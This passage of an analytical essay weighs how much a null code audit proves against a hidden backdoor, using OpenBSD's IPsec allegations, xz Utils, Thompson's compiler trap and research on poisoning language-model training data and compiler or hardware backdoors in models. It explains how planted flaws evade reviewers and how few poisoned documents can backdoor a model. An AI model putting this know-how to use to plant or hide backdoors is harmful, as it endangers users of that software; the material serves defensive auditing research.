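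Dugald Bell, the geologist whom an 1895 article credits with the slogan, did not follow it consistently himself. Two years later he argued that the sea had never covered the land in the way a rival theory of the ice age required, because it would have left traces all over the country and hardly any had turned up. He considered and rejected the possibility that glaciers had wiped the traces away. He had to rule this out because such destruction would have made the traces less likely to be found. Likewise, an audit is less likely to find evidence of a backdoor if a later rewrite removed it.

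BMF was right that a search cannot prove there is no backdoor, but clearing a system does not require proof. Finding no backdoor is worthless as evidence only when nobody has looked. OpenBSD's IPsec code had been public for over ten years without anyone reporting a backdoor, and how much that counts as evidence depends on how many people had been reading the code with security in mind. One Slashdot commenter wrote that without an audit, open-source code is no better audited than closed code. Another thought that the "many eyes" on it were "watching TV", and that these people would notice a bug that crashed their video recorder but not one that weakened security.

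### "We looked, so it is clean"

People who want to dismiss an accusation have an argument of their own:

1. If the code contained a backdoor, the review would have found it.
2. The review found no backdoor.
3. So the code does not contain one.

The logic is valid, but step 1 implies that the review had a sensitivity of 1, meaning it would have caught every backdoor. A Slashdot commenter questioned this, arguing that if people could find every problem just by looking at code, no software would have bugs.

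Mayo's work on testing is mostly about claims like step 1. In *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), she holds that data agreeing with a hypothesis are not evidence for it if the test would probably have produced equally good agreement even if the hypothesis were false. If the test had little ability to find flaws, "finding none would scarcely count" in the hypothesis's favour. Her stronger principle, in the 2022 post, is that a claim gains support when it survives a severe test, meaning one that was highly capable of exposing its flaws.

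Her requirement also rules out tests whose result somebody has settled in advance, by choosing the data or deciding how to interpret the data. A project that attributes every suspicious bug to carelessness would pass its own backdoor review whatever the code contained. De Raadt at least cited dates and employment as reasons for calling the starting-value bug an accident.

Sober and Mayo would both want to know the sensitivity, but they would describe a weak search differently. In the example, a search with sensitivity 0.05 that finds nothing raises the probability that the system is clean from 99.50% to 99.53%. The developer could advertise the second figure, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the assumption that backdoors are rare. On Mayo's account, the claim that the system is clean has passed only a weak test. She insists that the test is weak even if the claim is true or people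 have other good reasons to believe it.

Mayo also rejects measuring evidence by how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Her critics gave the example of a single white swan, which refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white". She replies that one swan is hardly a stringent test of the 90% claim. Similarly, an audit that finds no function sending keys to an outside address refutes the crudest version of the accusation, but a careless reader may count that as support for "the code is clean". The odds formula avoids this mistake only if "a backdoor" covers both subtle and crude backdoors and the sensitivity is averaged over all of them, weighted by how likely each kind is.

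Mayo (2025) and her opponents agree that much of the long dispute between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians is about whether a method's error rates should still matter once the data are in. For a simple null result, both sides need the probability of missing a backdoor, which is an error rate of the method and also appears in the numerator of Bayes' rule. A user deciding whether to keep the system needs the final probability that it has a backdoor. But a developer who wants credit for an audit should report its sensitivity, which doesn't depend on how rare backdoors were to begin with.

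### When the planter knows how the search works

A search that is good at finding accidental bugs can still miss a backdoor, because whoever plants it can study the reviewers' habits, run the same scanning tools in advance, and revise the code until nothing shows up. Commenters on Slashdot expected a backdoor to be either an ordinary exploitable bug or a set of fixed numbers in an encryption routine, chosen so that only someone with a secret key could exploit them. They thought deliberately confusing code was less likely because it would attract attention.

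*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) discusses a case with exact numbers: the Rabin–Miller test, which some encryption systems use to check that large numbers are prime. Each round of the test rejects a composite (non-prime) number with a probability of at least 0.75. The real probability is much higher for a composite picked at random. But the number may come from an adversary, who can look for a composite that is unusually likely to pass, so the user can count only on the guaranteed 0.75. A composite therefore passes $k$ rounds with a probability of at most $4^{-k}$.

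Code reviewers have no guaranteed minimum like that. A review that would catch 60% of accidental flaws might catch only 5% of flaws designed to get past it. If so, finding nothing leaves the probability in the example at 0.47%.

The planter's advantage has limits. The Rabin–Miller test keeps its guarantee because each round uses a random choice that the adversary could not have known when picking the number, and reviewers can likewise choose at random which files to examine most closely. Time also helps reviewers, because someone planting a backdoor in 2000 could not prepare for the tools of 2010 or 2026. Anything in the change history remains there for those new tools to search.

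### Searches that miss the same things

If one search with sensitivity 0.6 lowers the probability of a backdoor from 0.5% to 0.2%, a second should lower it to 0.08% and a third to 0.03%, but only if each search has its own independent chance of finding the backdoor.

Gunn and colleagues show how a fault shared by every test limits what repeated testing can establish. Enough rounds of the Rabin–Miller primality test should bring the risk of accepting a composite number below any chosen limit, and designers commonly aim for $2^{-128}$. But a cosmic ray could flip one bit of the testing program in the computer's memory and make it accept every number. The researchers estimate the probability of this at about $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ over a month. More rounds can't reduce that risk, because they all run on the same faulty program, so the real risk is over $2^{80}$ times what the designers intended.

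The same formula works for audits. If $c$ is the probability that a backdoor is of a kind the method can never see, and $m$ is the chance that one search misses a backdoor it could have seen, then

$$\text{probability that all } k \text{ searches miss} = c + (1-c)\,m^k.$$

Suppose a fifth of possible backdoors are invisible to the method, and each search has a 0.75 chance of finding any of the others. The sensitivity of a single search is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, as before, but repeating it achieves much less:

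| Searches, all with a null result | Probability of a backdoor if misses are independent | Probability if a fifth of backdoors are invisible to every search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.10% |

No number of audits can bring the probability below 0.1%, where it was before the accusation. A tampered compiler is this kind of blind spot for anyone who reads only the source code.

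Gunn and colleagues also find that unanimous evidence can be a bad sign. In their model of a police line-up, guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and a 1% chance that the line-up is biased against the suspect keeps the probability of guilt below 95%, however many witnesses pick the same person. Beyond a few witnesses, further agreement makes bias more likely and guilt less likely. Similarly, a code audit with no findings at all suggests that the reviewers weren't reading carefully, because large programs nearly always contain some ordinary bugs. OpenBSD's reviewers did find bugs in the cryptographic code, which is modest evidence that they would have noticed other problems too.

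The best-known experiment on whether separate people and tools share blind spots tested writing programs rather than searching them. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students each write a program to the same specification, then ran all the programs on a million inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if their mistakes had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. For the programs written in Rust, 6 shared failures were expected and 424 occurred. Using a different programmer or another company's AI evidently removes fewer shared mistakes than one would hope, although the common specification may have caused some of them.

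*QuiLL* (2025) is closer to an audit, since it had several language models look for known vulnerabilities in real software. Nearly all the models found and correctly explained some of the same flaws, and every model failed on several others. The weaker models mostly succeeded on a subset of what the stronger ones found, so they would have added little to the search. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice questions instead of code. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who commissions five audits from five leading models should therefore not multiply their miss rates.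 It would be better to combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as reading the source, testing the running program and checking the compiler.

### Planting faults to measure a search

All these calculations need a figure for sensitivity, which reviewers can't get by counting what they found, because nobody knows how much they missed. They can estimate it by error seeding, in which someone plants faults and keeps a list, the reviewers search without seeing the list, and the share of planted faults they find is the estimate. *Software Quality*, an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, attributes the technique to Harlan Mills of IBM, who used it to estimate how many faults were left in a program.

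Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* sets the calculation as an exercise. Someone plants 100 faults in a program, and testers find 73 of them along with 219 real ones. If the planted faults are typical, the testers have found 73% of the real faults, so the program started with about 219 / 0.73 = 300 real faults and 81 remain. Only the 73% detection rate matters for a backdoor accusation. If a search with that detection rate found nothing, the probability in the worked example would fall from 0.5% to about 0.13%.

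A handful of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of the reviewers' detection rate. If they find 6 out of 10, the best estimate is 0.6, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.88. In the worked example, that range puts the probability of a backdoor after a null result between 0.06% and 0.37%.

DARPA has done this on a large scale. Its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes a contest in which seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of code for planted vulnerabilities. Together they found 54 of 63, or 86%. The organisers had first given the total as 70, which would have made it 77%, so an exact list of what was planted matters. The systems also found 18 real, unplanted vulnerabilities. Finding these helped the software's maintainers, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to real flaws, because nobody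 knows how many there were.

The weak point of error seeding is its assumption that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption using more than 80 years of computing time and eight fuzzers, programs that feed a target many altered inputs and watch for crashes. In the 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs. Of the 150 they missed, 96 were in a single program, where the planting method could not guarantee that any input would trigger the bugs. The same collection contained 50 publicly documented real bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them. Bundt and colleagues suggest that the planted bugs were too close to the path a program normally takes through its code, where fuzzers spend most of their effort. An estimate based on the planted bugs would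 have put the fuzzers' sensitivity at about 0.85, although it was near zero for the real ones.

The bias can also go the other way. Andrews (2005) found that faults made by small automatic changes to the code were about as hard to detect as real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder. This bias is a defect in an ordinary quality check, but it is closer to what reviewers need in a backdoor search, because a backdoor is itself a fault that somebody planted by hand and wanted to hide.

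The best faults for testing a backdoor search would be planted by people who know the reviewers' methods and are rewarded for each one the reviewers miss. Researchers can run the same test on neural networks by training a trigger into a model and giving the model to a team that doesn't know the trigger. The resulting detection rate applies to opponents about as skilled as the people who planted the faults, and an intelligence agency may well be more skilled.

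## How often reading source code misses what is there

Nobody planted test faults in OpenBSD's encryption code before the 2010 review, so nobody measured how many the reviewers would have caught. People argued about the catch rate instead, mostly that of the ten years of reading before the review.

### The dispute about ten years of readers

Schmehl (2010), a security analyst, argued in *Allegations regarding OpenBSD IPSEC* that Perry's story required too much. For it to be true, whoever altered the code had to be cleverer than everyone who worked on it afterwards. Organisations with their own security staff had to overlook traffic going to an unexpected place, and no later edit could have broken the backdoor or made it misbehave noticeably. Schmehl thought that cryptography was probably the most scrutinised code in use. He still wanted an audit, because he thought audits were always useful,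 but he saw no reason to assume the worst.

The replies were mostly examples of old bugs. Zalewski cited a Linux bug that had existed for eight years, and Berjoza (2010) cited a Unix bug that was 25 years old. Berjoza also quoted another poster, who asked how many of the people saying "anyone can read the source" understood cryptography, and how many of those ever looked at a BSD system.

The most relevant example, from Kletnieks (2010), is a flaw in Debian, a version of Linux. In 2006 a Debian maintainer removed some lines from an encryption library because a memory-checking tool had flagged them. Those lines had supplied nearly all the randomness in new keys. Without them, a given type of computer could produce only about 32,000 different keys of each kind, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Nobody noticed for nearly two years. Pinkham (2010) added that the famous long-missed flaws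 were presumably accidents, and that knowledgeable people trying to hide a flaw would make it harder to find.

Schmehl's point about traffic counts against a backdoor that sends data somewhere, but Perry had alleged leaks of encryption keys, and an eavesdropper could exploit those just by recording the encrypted traffic the VPN was already sending. Schmehl's point about later edits is a good one, although such an edit could also have removed the evidence the 2010 reviewers were looking for.

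His main argument depends on how many people could have recognised the flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people read the code and each has a 1% chance of noticing it. The chance that they all miss it is $0.99^{1000}$, about 1 in 23,000. If only 20 of them know enough cryptography to notice it, and each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that they all miss it rises to $0.95^{20}$, or 36%.

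### A 27-year-old crash

A flaw since found in OpenBSD's own code is a better example than any in that thread. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic described a flaw that let anyone on the internet crash any OpenBSD machine that answered connections over TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet traffic reliably and in order. Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview had found the flaw.

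A TCP feature called selective acknowledgement, or SACK, lets the receiver report which ranges of data have arrived, so that the sender can resend only the gaps. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998. When sending, it keeps a list of gaps, and a new report can cause it to delete a gap or add one at the end. If a single report caused it to delete the only gap and then add another, the code would write through a pointer that no longer pointed to anything, and the machine would crash.

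That looked impossible, because to do both, the reported range had to start at or before the gap and also after the highest data the receiver had acknowledged, which lies beyond the gap. But TCP numbers its data with 32-bit numbers that wrap round to zero, like hours on a clock, and OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way round. On a clock with 16 hours, suppose the gap starts at 2, the highest acknowledged data is at 4, and an attacker sends a range that starts at 11. Going from 2 to 11 takes nine steps forwards or seven backwards, so the code treats 11 as before 2. Going from 4 to 11 takes seven steps forwards, so the code also treats 11 as after 4. Genuine reports never contain numbers that far away, but the code checked only the end of the range, not its start.

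OpenBSD (2026) fixed this on 25 March by checking the start of the range and checking for the null pointer. The patch shows that the comment beside the faulty line had contained the assumption that failed: "Last hole is p (and it's not NULL)".

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, looked up the patched lines in OpenBSD's change history and found that the code around them was 25 to 27 years old, so this flaw was there in 2010. It was in the TCP code, which Perry had not mentioned and the reviewers had no special reason to read, so the fact that they missed it is little evidence of how good their review was. The flaw's long survival is strong evidence against the idea that many years of public reading will expose every flaw, even in a system known mainly for its security.

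The researchers asked the model to rank each file by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. They then started separate copies of the model on different files, with a prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

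### The IPsec fixes of 2026

Flaws also turned up that year in the part of OpenBSD that Perry had accused. In July OpenBSD (2026) tightened the checks on incoming IPsec packets to prevent crashes, changing three files:

- In cryptosoft.c, the new code rejects a packet that expands to more than its buffer can hold when the system decompresses it.
- In ip_ah.c, it drops a packet too short to contain the authentication header that the next lines read.
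- In ipsec_input.c, it drops packets longer than the internet protocol allows.

The flaw in cryptosoft.c shouldn't be treated as suspicious just because Wright said in 2010 that he had worked on cryptosoft. The patch shows only when each file was last revised before the fix, which was 2021 for cryptosoft.c and 2025 for the other two. Nobody can say whether the checks were already missing in 2010, or who left them out, without tracing the individual lines further back.

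OpenBSD's (2026) list of fixes for release 7.9 contains several more. On 20 October the project fixed a kernel memory overflow that a remote attacker could trigger when IPsec used AES-GMAC, a method for authenticating packets. It affected only machines with certain encryption hardware. A few weeks earlier, the developers had fixed a flaw in one of the two programs that set up IPsec keys. The program could apply the result of a certificate check to the wrong party. The entry for the other program, isakmpd, lists only "numerous bugs". The list does not show when any of these flaws was introduced.

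None of this is evidence that anyone planted the flaws. Missing length checks are among the most common mistakes in C. A flaw may also be newer than the line of code that contains it. Carlini and colleagues describe a 2003 mistake in FFmpeg, a video library, that was harmless until someone reorganised the surrounding code in 2010.

### TrueCrypt and xz Utils

TrueCrypt, a free disk encryption program, had anonymous developers, and many people wondered whether it contained a backdoor. Supporters paid for a professional audit, and in April 2015 the auditors reported that they had found no evidence of a deliberate backdoor. That September James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, found two flaws in TrueCrypt's Windows driver, one of which let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The flaws didn't break the encryption, and they looked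 like accidents, so they didn't contradict the auditors' report. But an earlier phase of the audit had covered the driver, and specialists checking it for a backdoor had missed a serious flaw.

xz Utils, a widely used compression library, did contain a backdoor. An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer, and in early 2024 released versions that gave the attacker secret access to many Linux machines through OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to xz.

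Someone reading the source code in the public repository would have had little chance of finding the backdoor. The attackers had disguised the harmful code as compressed test files, which people cannot read, and had put the instruction that unpacked it only in the release package. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that they also disabled the project's automated fuzzing, and that a cryptographic check kept the backdoor from activating for anyone but them. Still, once Freund was suspicious, he could analyze the software and explain publicly what was wrong with it. The bad versions had been out for only about five weeks.

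### Giving reviewers flaws that somebody already knows about

The cases above are the ones that eventually came to light, so they can't show how often reviewers succeed. Experiments with known flaws can.

In one experiment, 30 hired developers each reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. The more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. People who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill was probably a greater willingness to report things.

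Warnings can help reviewers find flaws. In another experiment, 146 people reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. They did far better when the code made the possible attack easy to picture. Telling them what to look for helped some of those who had missed the flaw, although many still could not find it. Perry's email was a vague warning, so an hour of reading after it was probably worth more than an hour before it. This is another reason to give ten years of ordinary reading less weight than Schmehl did.

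Accidental flaws are an imperfect substitute for backdoors, which are hidden on purpose. In a graduate security course at Rice University, pairs of students had two weeks to rig a simulated voting machine of about 2,000 lines of code and hide their changes. Each pair then spent a week auditing two other pairs' versions, but could not compare them line by line with the original.

Some of the changes were devious. One pair guessed that testers would cast only a few votes, so they made the cheating start after a set number of votes. Another changed how the program compared candidates, so that if one candidate's name was the start of another's, the program counted them as the same person. One then received the votes for both, and the other disappeared from the results.

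Two pairs audited each version. Both pairs found the rigging in about two-thirds of cases, and at least one pair found it in all but one. This implies that a single pair finds the rigging very roughly 80% of the time. Some auditors noticed a change, including the one that merged two candidates, without working out what it did. In a real dispute, they might have reported it as an ordinary bug.

The 80 per cent rate is encouraging, but these auditors had unusual advantages. They already knew the untampered version, the program was short and well commented, and they knew that somebody had almost certainly altered it. An operating system's network code is far longer, and its reviewers don't know whether there is anything to find.

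Auditors may also need help from the people they suspect. Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner planted a bug in their own voting software and asked reviewers to find it. According to the rules reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), they told the reviewers which 100 lines to search and warned them to treat the pair as adversaries who might lie. To save time, Yee and Wagner promised to answer truthfully any question whose answer the reviewers could in principle check themselves, such as how the program behaved when it ran. OpenBSD's reviewers could have asked Wright the same kind of question without having to trust him.

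### Code written to look innocent

Pinkham had mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write harmful code that passes a visual inspection. Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, collected entries from this and similar contests for an American defence research institute. Many relied on a few familiar mistakes, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using one equals sign instead of two, as in the Linux attempt of 2003. Others used comments, and the organisers of a JavaScript contest admitted that they tended to skip code with a good comment above it. The incorrect comment in OpenBSD's SACK code may well have had the same effect unintentionally.

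Wheeler was fairly optimistic about these tricks. Editors that colour comments differently from live code, tools that lay code out in a standard way and automatic warnings from compilers should catch many of them. (They are not foolproof. Wheeler missed one of the tricks himself because the difference in colour was too slight.)

Cryptography was the exception, because winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest often exploited technical weaknesses that most programmers would not recognise however clearly an editor displayed the code. Wheeler therefore concluded that specialists must review such code in depth. His conclusion supports the poster who asked how many readers "actually" understood cryptography. It also means that how many cryptographers read OpenBSD's IPsec code in December 2010 matters more than how many people read it in total.

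### Machines that look for planted backdoors

AI agents can read more code than any group of volunteers, and researchers have begun testing them on planted backdoors. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open-source servers and compiled them. They gave the agents only the compiled programs and tools for translating machine code into a more readable form. In most tasks, an agent had to name the function containing the backdoor to succeed. Searching compiled programs is harder than reading source code, but a skilled person could find these backdoors fairly easily.

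The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. On clean programs, models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. The researchers were most struck by a failure involving dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses. They had added seven lines that ran any command an attacker put in a certain field of a network message. Opus 4.6 found the function and identified that it ran commands, but classified this as probably a normal feature without checking where the commands came from.

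In a later ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. The ranking does not cover Mythos Preview or the models that followed, which would probably do better.

Kokkonis and colleagues used a tool called Lily, which relies on fuzzing instead of a language model. Lily runs the old and new versions of a program on many altered inputs for ten minutes and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system for each input. It raises an alarm if an input makes the new version produce a combination of these kinds that appears neither in that version's normal tests nor in the old version. In vsFTPd, a file server that attackers tampered with in 2011, a username containing ":)" opened a channel through which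 anyone could control the machine. Lily found the trigger and narrowed the 1,407 changed lines to seven.

With the odds formula, these results show how much a report of "nothing found" from each search would be worth:

| Search | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean code | A null result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, individual changes | 90% | 0.2% | 0.10 |
| Lily, whole releases | 83% | 4.3% | 0.18 |
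| GPT-5.2 Codex, compiled programs | 46% | 0% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, compiled programs | 49% | 17% | 0.61 |

The last column counts every missed backdoor as a clean report. This makes the language models look slightly worse than they should, because in some of those cases they raised an alarm about the wrong function. Gemini found more backdoors than Codex, but its null result is weaker evidence that the code is clean because of its false alarms.

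Lily's figures would not apply to Perry's accusation. The tool compares two versions, so it can't find a backdoor that was already in both. It also assumes that any meaningful backdoor has to make requests to the operating system. That is reasonable for a file-server backdoor that gives an attacker control of the machine. But OpenBSD's IPsec code runs inside the operating system, and a change that made its keys easier to guess would not need to make any unusual requests. Attackers can also hide a backdoor in code that the test inputs don't reach. In a sample of real changes to 12 projects, the inputs reached only about a third of the code on average.

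### Why a crash is easier to confirm than a leak

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify. If a model reports that an input makes a program write outside its memory, someone can run the program on that input under a checking tool and see whether it does. Because a crash confirms the report, the search can run thousands of times with little human attention. All 112 reports of this kind sent to the makers of Firefox from an earlier model were real bugs.

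A deliberate weakness in encryption need not cause a crash or any other obvious failure. After the Debian mistake, servers still accepted every key, messages arrived, and a single weak key looked no different from a good one. To see the problem, somebody had to know how much randomness should go into a key, or compare many keys and notice that they repeated. The predictable starting values that OpenBSD fixed in 2010 were also hard to notice, because packets were still encrypted and decrypted correctly. A weakness that depends on specially chosen numbers can be even harder to confirm, because only the person who holds the matching secret can demonstrate the attack.

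AI can still find such flaws. Mythos Preview found errors in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, including some that allowed an attacker to forge certificates or decrypt messages. But Carlini and colleagues point out that their near-perfect method of checking the model's reports doesn't work for logic errors. A specialist has to judge each report, so specialists become the bottleneck as the number of reports grows. Even confirming a flaw doesn't show whether it was intentional.

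If a search with a model like Mythos Preview found no backdoor in OpenBSD's IPsec code, that result would be good evidence against a planted memory error. It would be weaker evidence against a subtle leak, but nobody has measured how much weaker.

### When the program does not match its source

On the evening the allegations became public, a member of the New York user group to which Khandkar had forwarded them replied with nothing but a link to a lecture from 1984. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had explained how a program could contain a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source code. It works like this:

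1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the login program and, while translating it, adds a secret password.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would see that change. So the attacker makes a second change, which causes the compiler to recognise its own source and add both changes to it.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the original source.

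The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who uses the installed compiler to build a new one from its clean source gets a compiler with both changes in it.

Schmehl's argument about later edits applies well here. The compiler has to keep recognising both programs for years as other people rewrite them, without causing odd behaviour. OpenBSD has since moved its main platforms to Clang, a compiler that had not been written in 2000. A trap from that year would have had to recognise Clang and alter it correctly.

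There is also a direct test. Wheeler set it out most fully in a 2009 dissertation and called it *diverse double-compiling*. Let $A$ be the compiler under suspicion, as an executable file, and $s$ its source code. Honest use of $A$ to compile $s$ should reproduce $A$ exactly. The tester needs a second compiler, $T$, preferably by different people, and then takes two steps:

$$T \text{ compiles } s \rightarrow A_1, \qquad A_1 \text{ compiles } s \rightarrow A_2.$$

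$A_1$ will not match $A$, because $T$ chooses different machine instructions. But $A_1$ should behave as $s$ specifies, so it should translate $s$ as an honest $A$ would. $A_2$ should therefore be identical to $A$, bit for bit. If $A$ contains Thompson's trap, $A_2$ will lack it and the files will differ. $T$ can have other backdoors, provided it lacks one that recognises $A$'s source and inserts the same trap, so an attacker would have to subvert both compilers in matching ways.

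Most users never compile their own software, so they also need to know that the file they download was built from the published source. Two people who compile the same source usually get slightly different files, because compilers record details such as the date and folder names. Debian and other projects have removed many of these differences to achieve *reproducible builds*, in which everyone who follows the same instructions gets exactly the same file. If someone tampers with the official build machine, its output will no longer match what independent builders get.

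If these builders shared a tampered compiler, they would all get the same tampered result, so diverse double-compiling is still useful. They would also have reproduced the xz backdoor if they had started from the xz release package, because the attacker had tampered with the package before anyone compiled it. Comparing the package with the public repository would have shown the extra instruction. In each case, a successful check proves only that the program matches certain source code. Somebody still has to read that code and may miss something.

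### What readers of source code can still do

Once a reviewer points to a suspicious line of source code, other people can work out what it does. The SACK flaw had survived for 27 years, but after Mythos Preview found it, anyone who knew C could follow the explanation and see why the two new checks fixed it, without having to trust Anthropic or the model.

They can also find out where the line came from. Willison dated the SACK code from public records, and in 2011 Smørgrav used the same kind of history to work out who had changed OpenBSD's starting values and when. The name on a change doesn't prove who made it. In 2021, attackers broke into the server that held the source of PHP, a programming language, and put the names of two well-known PHP developers on their backdoor. But the history still recorded each step, including the attackers putting the backdoor back after someone removed it,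 so the project could see what it had to undo.

Reviewers can also improve the program without settling the accusation. OpenBSD's random starting values protect users whether or not the old ones were an accident. Some improvements help against flaws that nobody has found. When the developers fixed isakmpd in October 2026, they also deleted some of its debugging and logging features so they could restrict which files it may open and what it may ask the operating system to do. An attacker who takes over isakmpd through a remaining bug, planted or accidental, can now do less damage.

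## Why a trained model cannot be read like source code

Suppose somebody accuses the message-filter company of hiding the heron rule in its neural network. The company could publish all the code it wrote, and reviewers as careful as OpenBSD's could read every line. They might find a bug that lets an attacker crash the server, or a mistake in how the training program loads its files, but they would not find the heron rule, because it would be in the weights and the code only carries out what the weights encode.

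Auditing a model's code can find flaws in that code, and finding none is some evidence that nobody tampered with it. But such a result is hardly any evidence that the model has no triggered behaviour, because that behaviour can be stored in the weights even when every line of code is clean.

### From the training data to the chip

A model passes through several hands and several programs before anyone uses it, and an attacker could interfere at any of these links. Even a perfect audit of one link would leave most of the others open:

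| Link | What a perfect audit would rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned examples | A tampered training program, or changes after training |
| Training program | Code that plants a behaviour during training | Poisoned data, which an honest program will learn from |
| Finished weights | A backdoor in the weights at that point | Later fine-tuning, or the system that runs the model |
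| Later fine-tuning | Poison added at that stage | A backdoor that the model already had |
| Software that runs the model | Malicious code, including in the compiler | Anything in the weights |
| Hardware | A tampered chip | Anything in the weights or the software |

Nobody yet knows how to do a perfect audit of the weights.

The code-auditing methods used on OpenBSD in 2010 work best on the training program. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes an attack that plants a backdoor through tampered training code, without the attacker ever touching the data. The model still learns its main task, so the developer's unit tests pass, but someone who read the code closely could find the tampering.

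*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, points out that a developer who collects data from many sources can follow an honest training process and still end up with an infected model. A developer's denial is therefore weaker evidence than Wright's was in 2010, when he wrote that he had not added backdoors to OpenBSD. Wright was in a position to know, whereas a model's developer could sincerely deny a backdoor and be wrong.

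Tampering can also happen after training. Before a model runs on a particular chip, a compiler often translates it into instructions for that chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this translation, much as Thompson's compiler did to the login program. An auditor who checked the data and the original weights would find nothing, because the backdoor is added later. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) tampered only with an image-generating model's random-number generator, leaving the weights bit-for-bit identical to the official release. *Evil from Within* (2023) tampered with the chip itself. Even on chips that have not been tampered with, the same weights can give different answers on different machines, and in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this.

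Clifford and colleagues conclude that reviewers can reliably find some backdoors only at the stage where the attacker inserted them, so each link needs its own assurance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a backdoor is equally likely to have entered at any of the six links, and that reviewers perfectly audit two of them, the training program and the running software. They would catch a third of all backdoors. Finding nothing would lower the probability of a backdoor in the earlier worked example only from 0.5% to about 0.33%.

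### How few documents can be enough

Outsiders can reach the training data more easily than any other part of a model's supply chain, because developers collect much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, to plant a backdoor. For a large model that would be an enormous amount of text, so large models seemed fairly safe.

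*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute), trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

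The attack was meant to make a poisoned model produce random text after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers ran 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the outputs, which measures how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 already meant visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

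Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's data, or about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, and 0.0035% of the standard amount of data for the smallest. The attack worked at both sizes, even though the share differed by a factor of more than twenty.

At 250 words a minute, without stopping, a person would need roughly 1,500 years to read 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents would take up about 21 hours of that. A program can read far faster, but it has to detect nearly every poisoned document, because missing a few hundred may be enough to leave a backdoor in the model.

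Anthropic, however, describes the behaviours as "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also notes that attackers have trouble getting even a few documents into a particular dataset. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened it.

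A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, combined later training with a harmful payload, a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They pre-trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text and poisoned only this text. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer.

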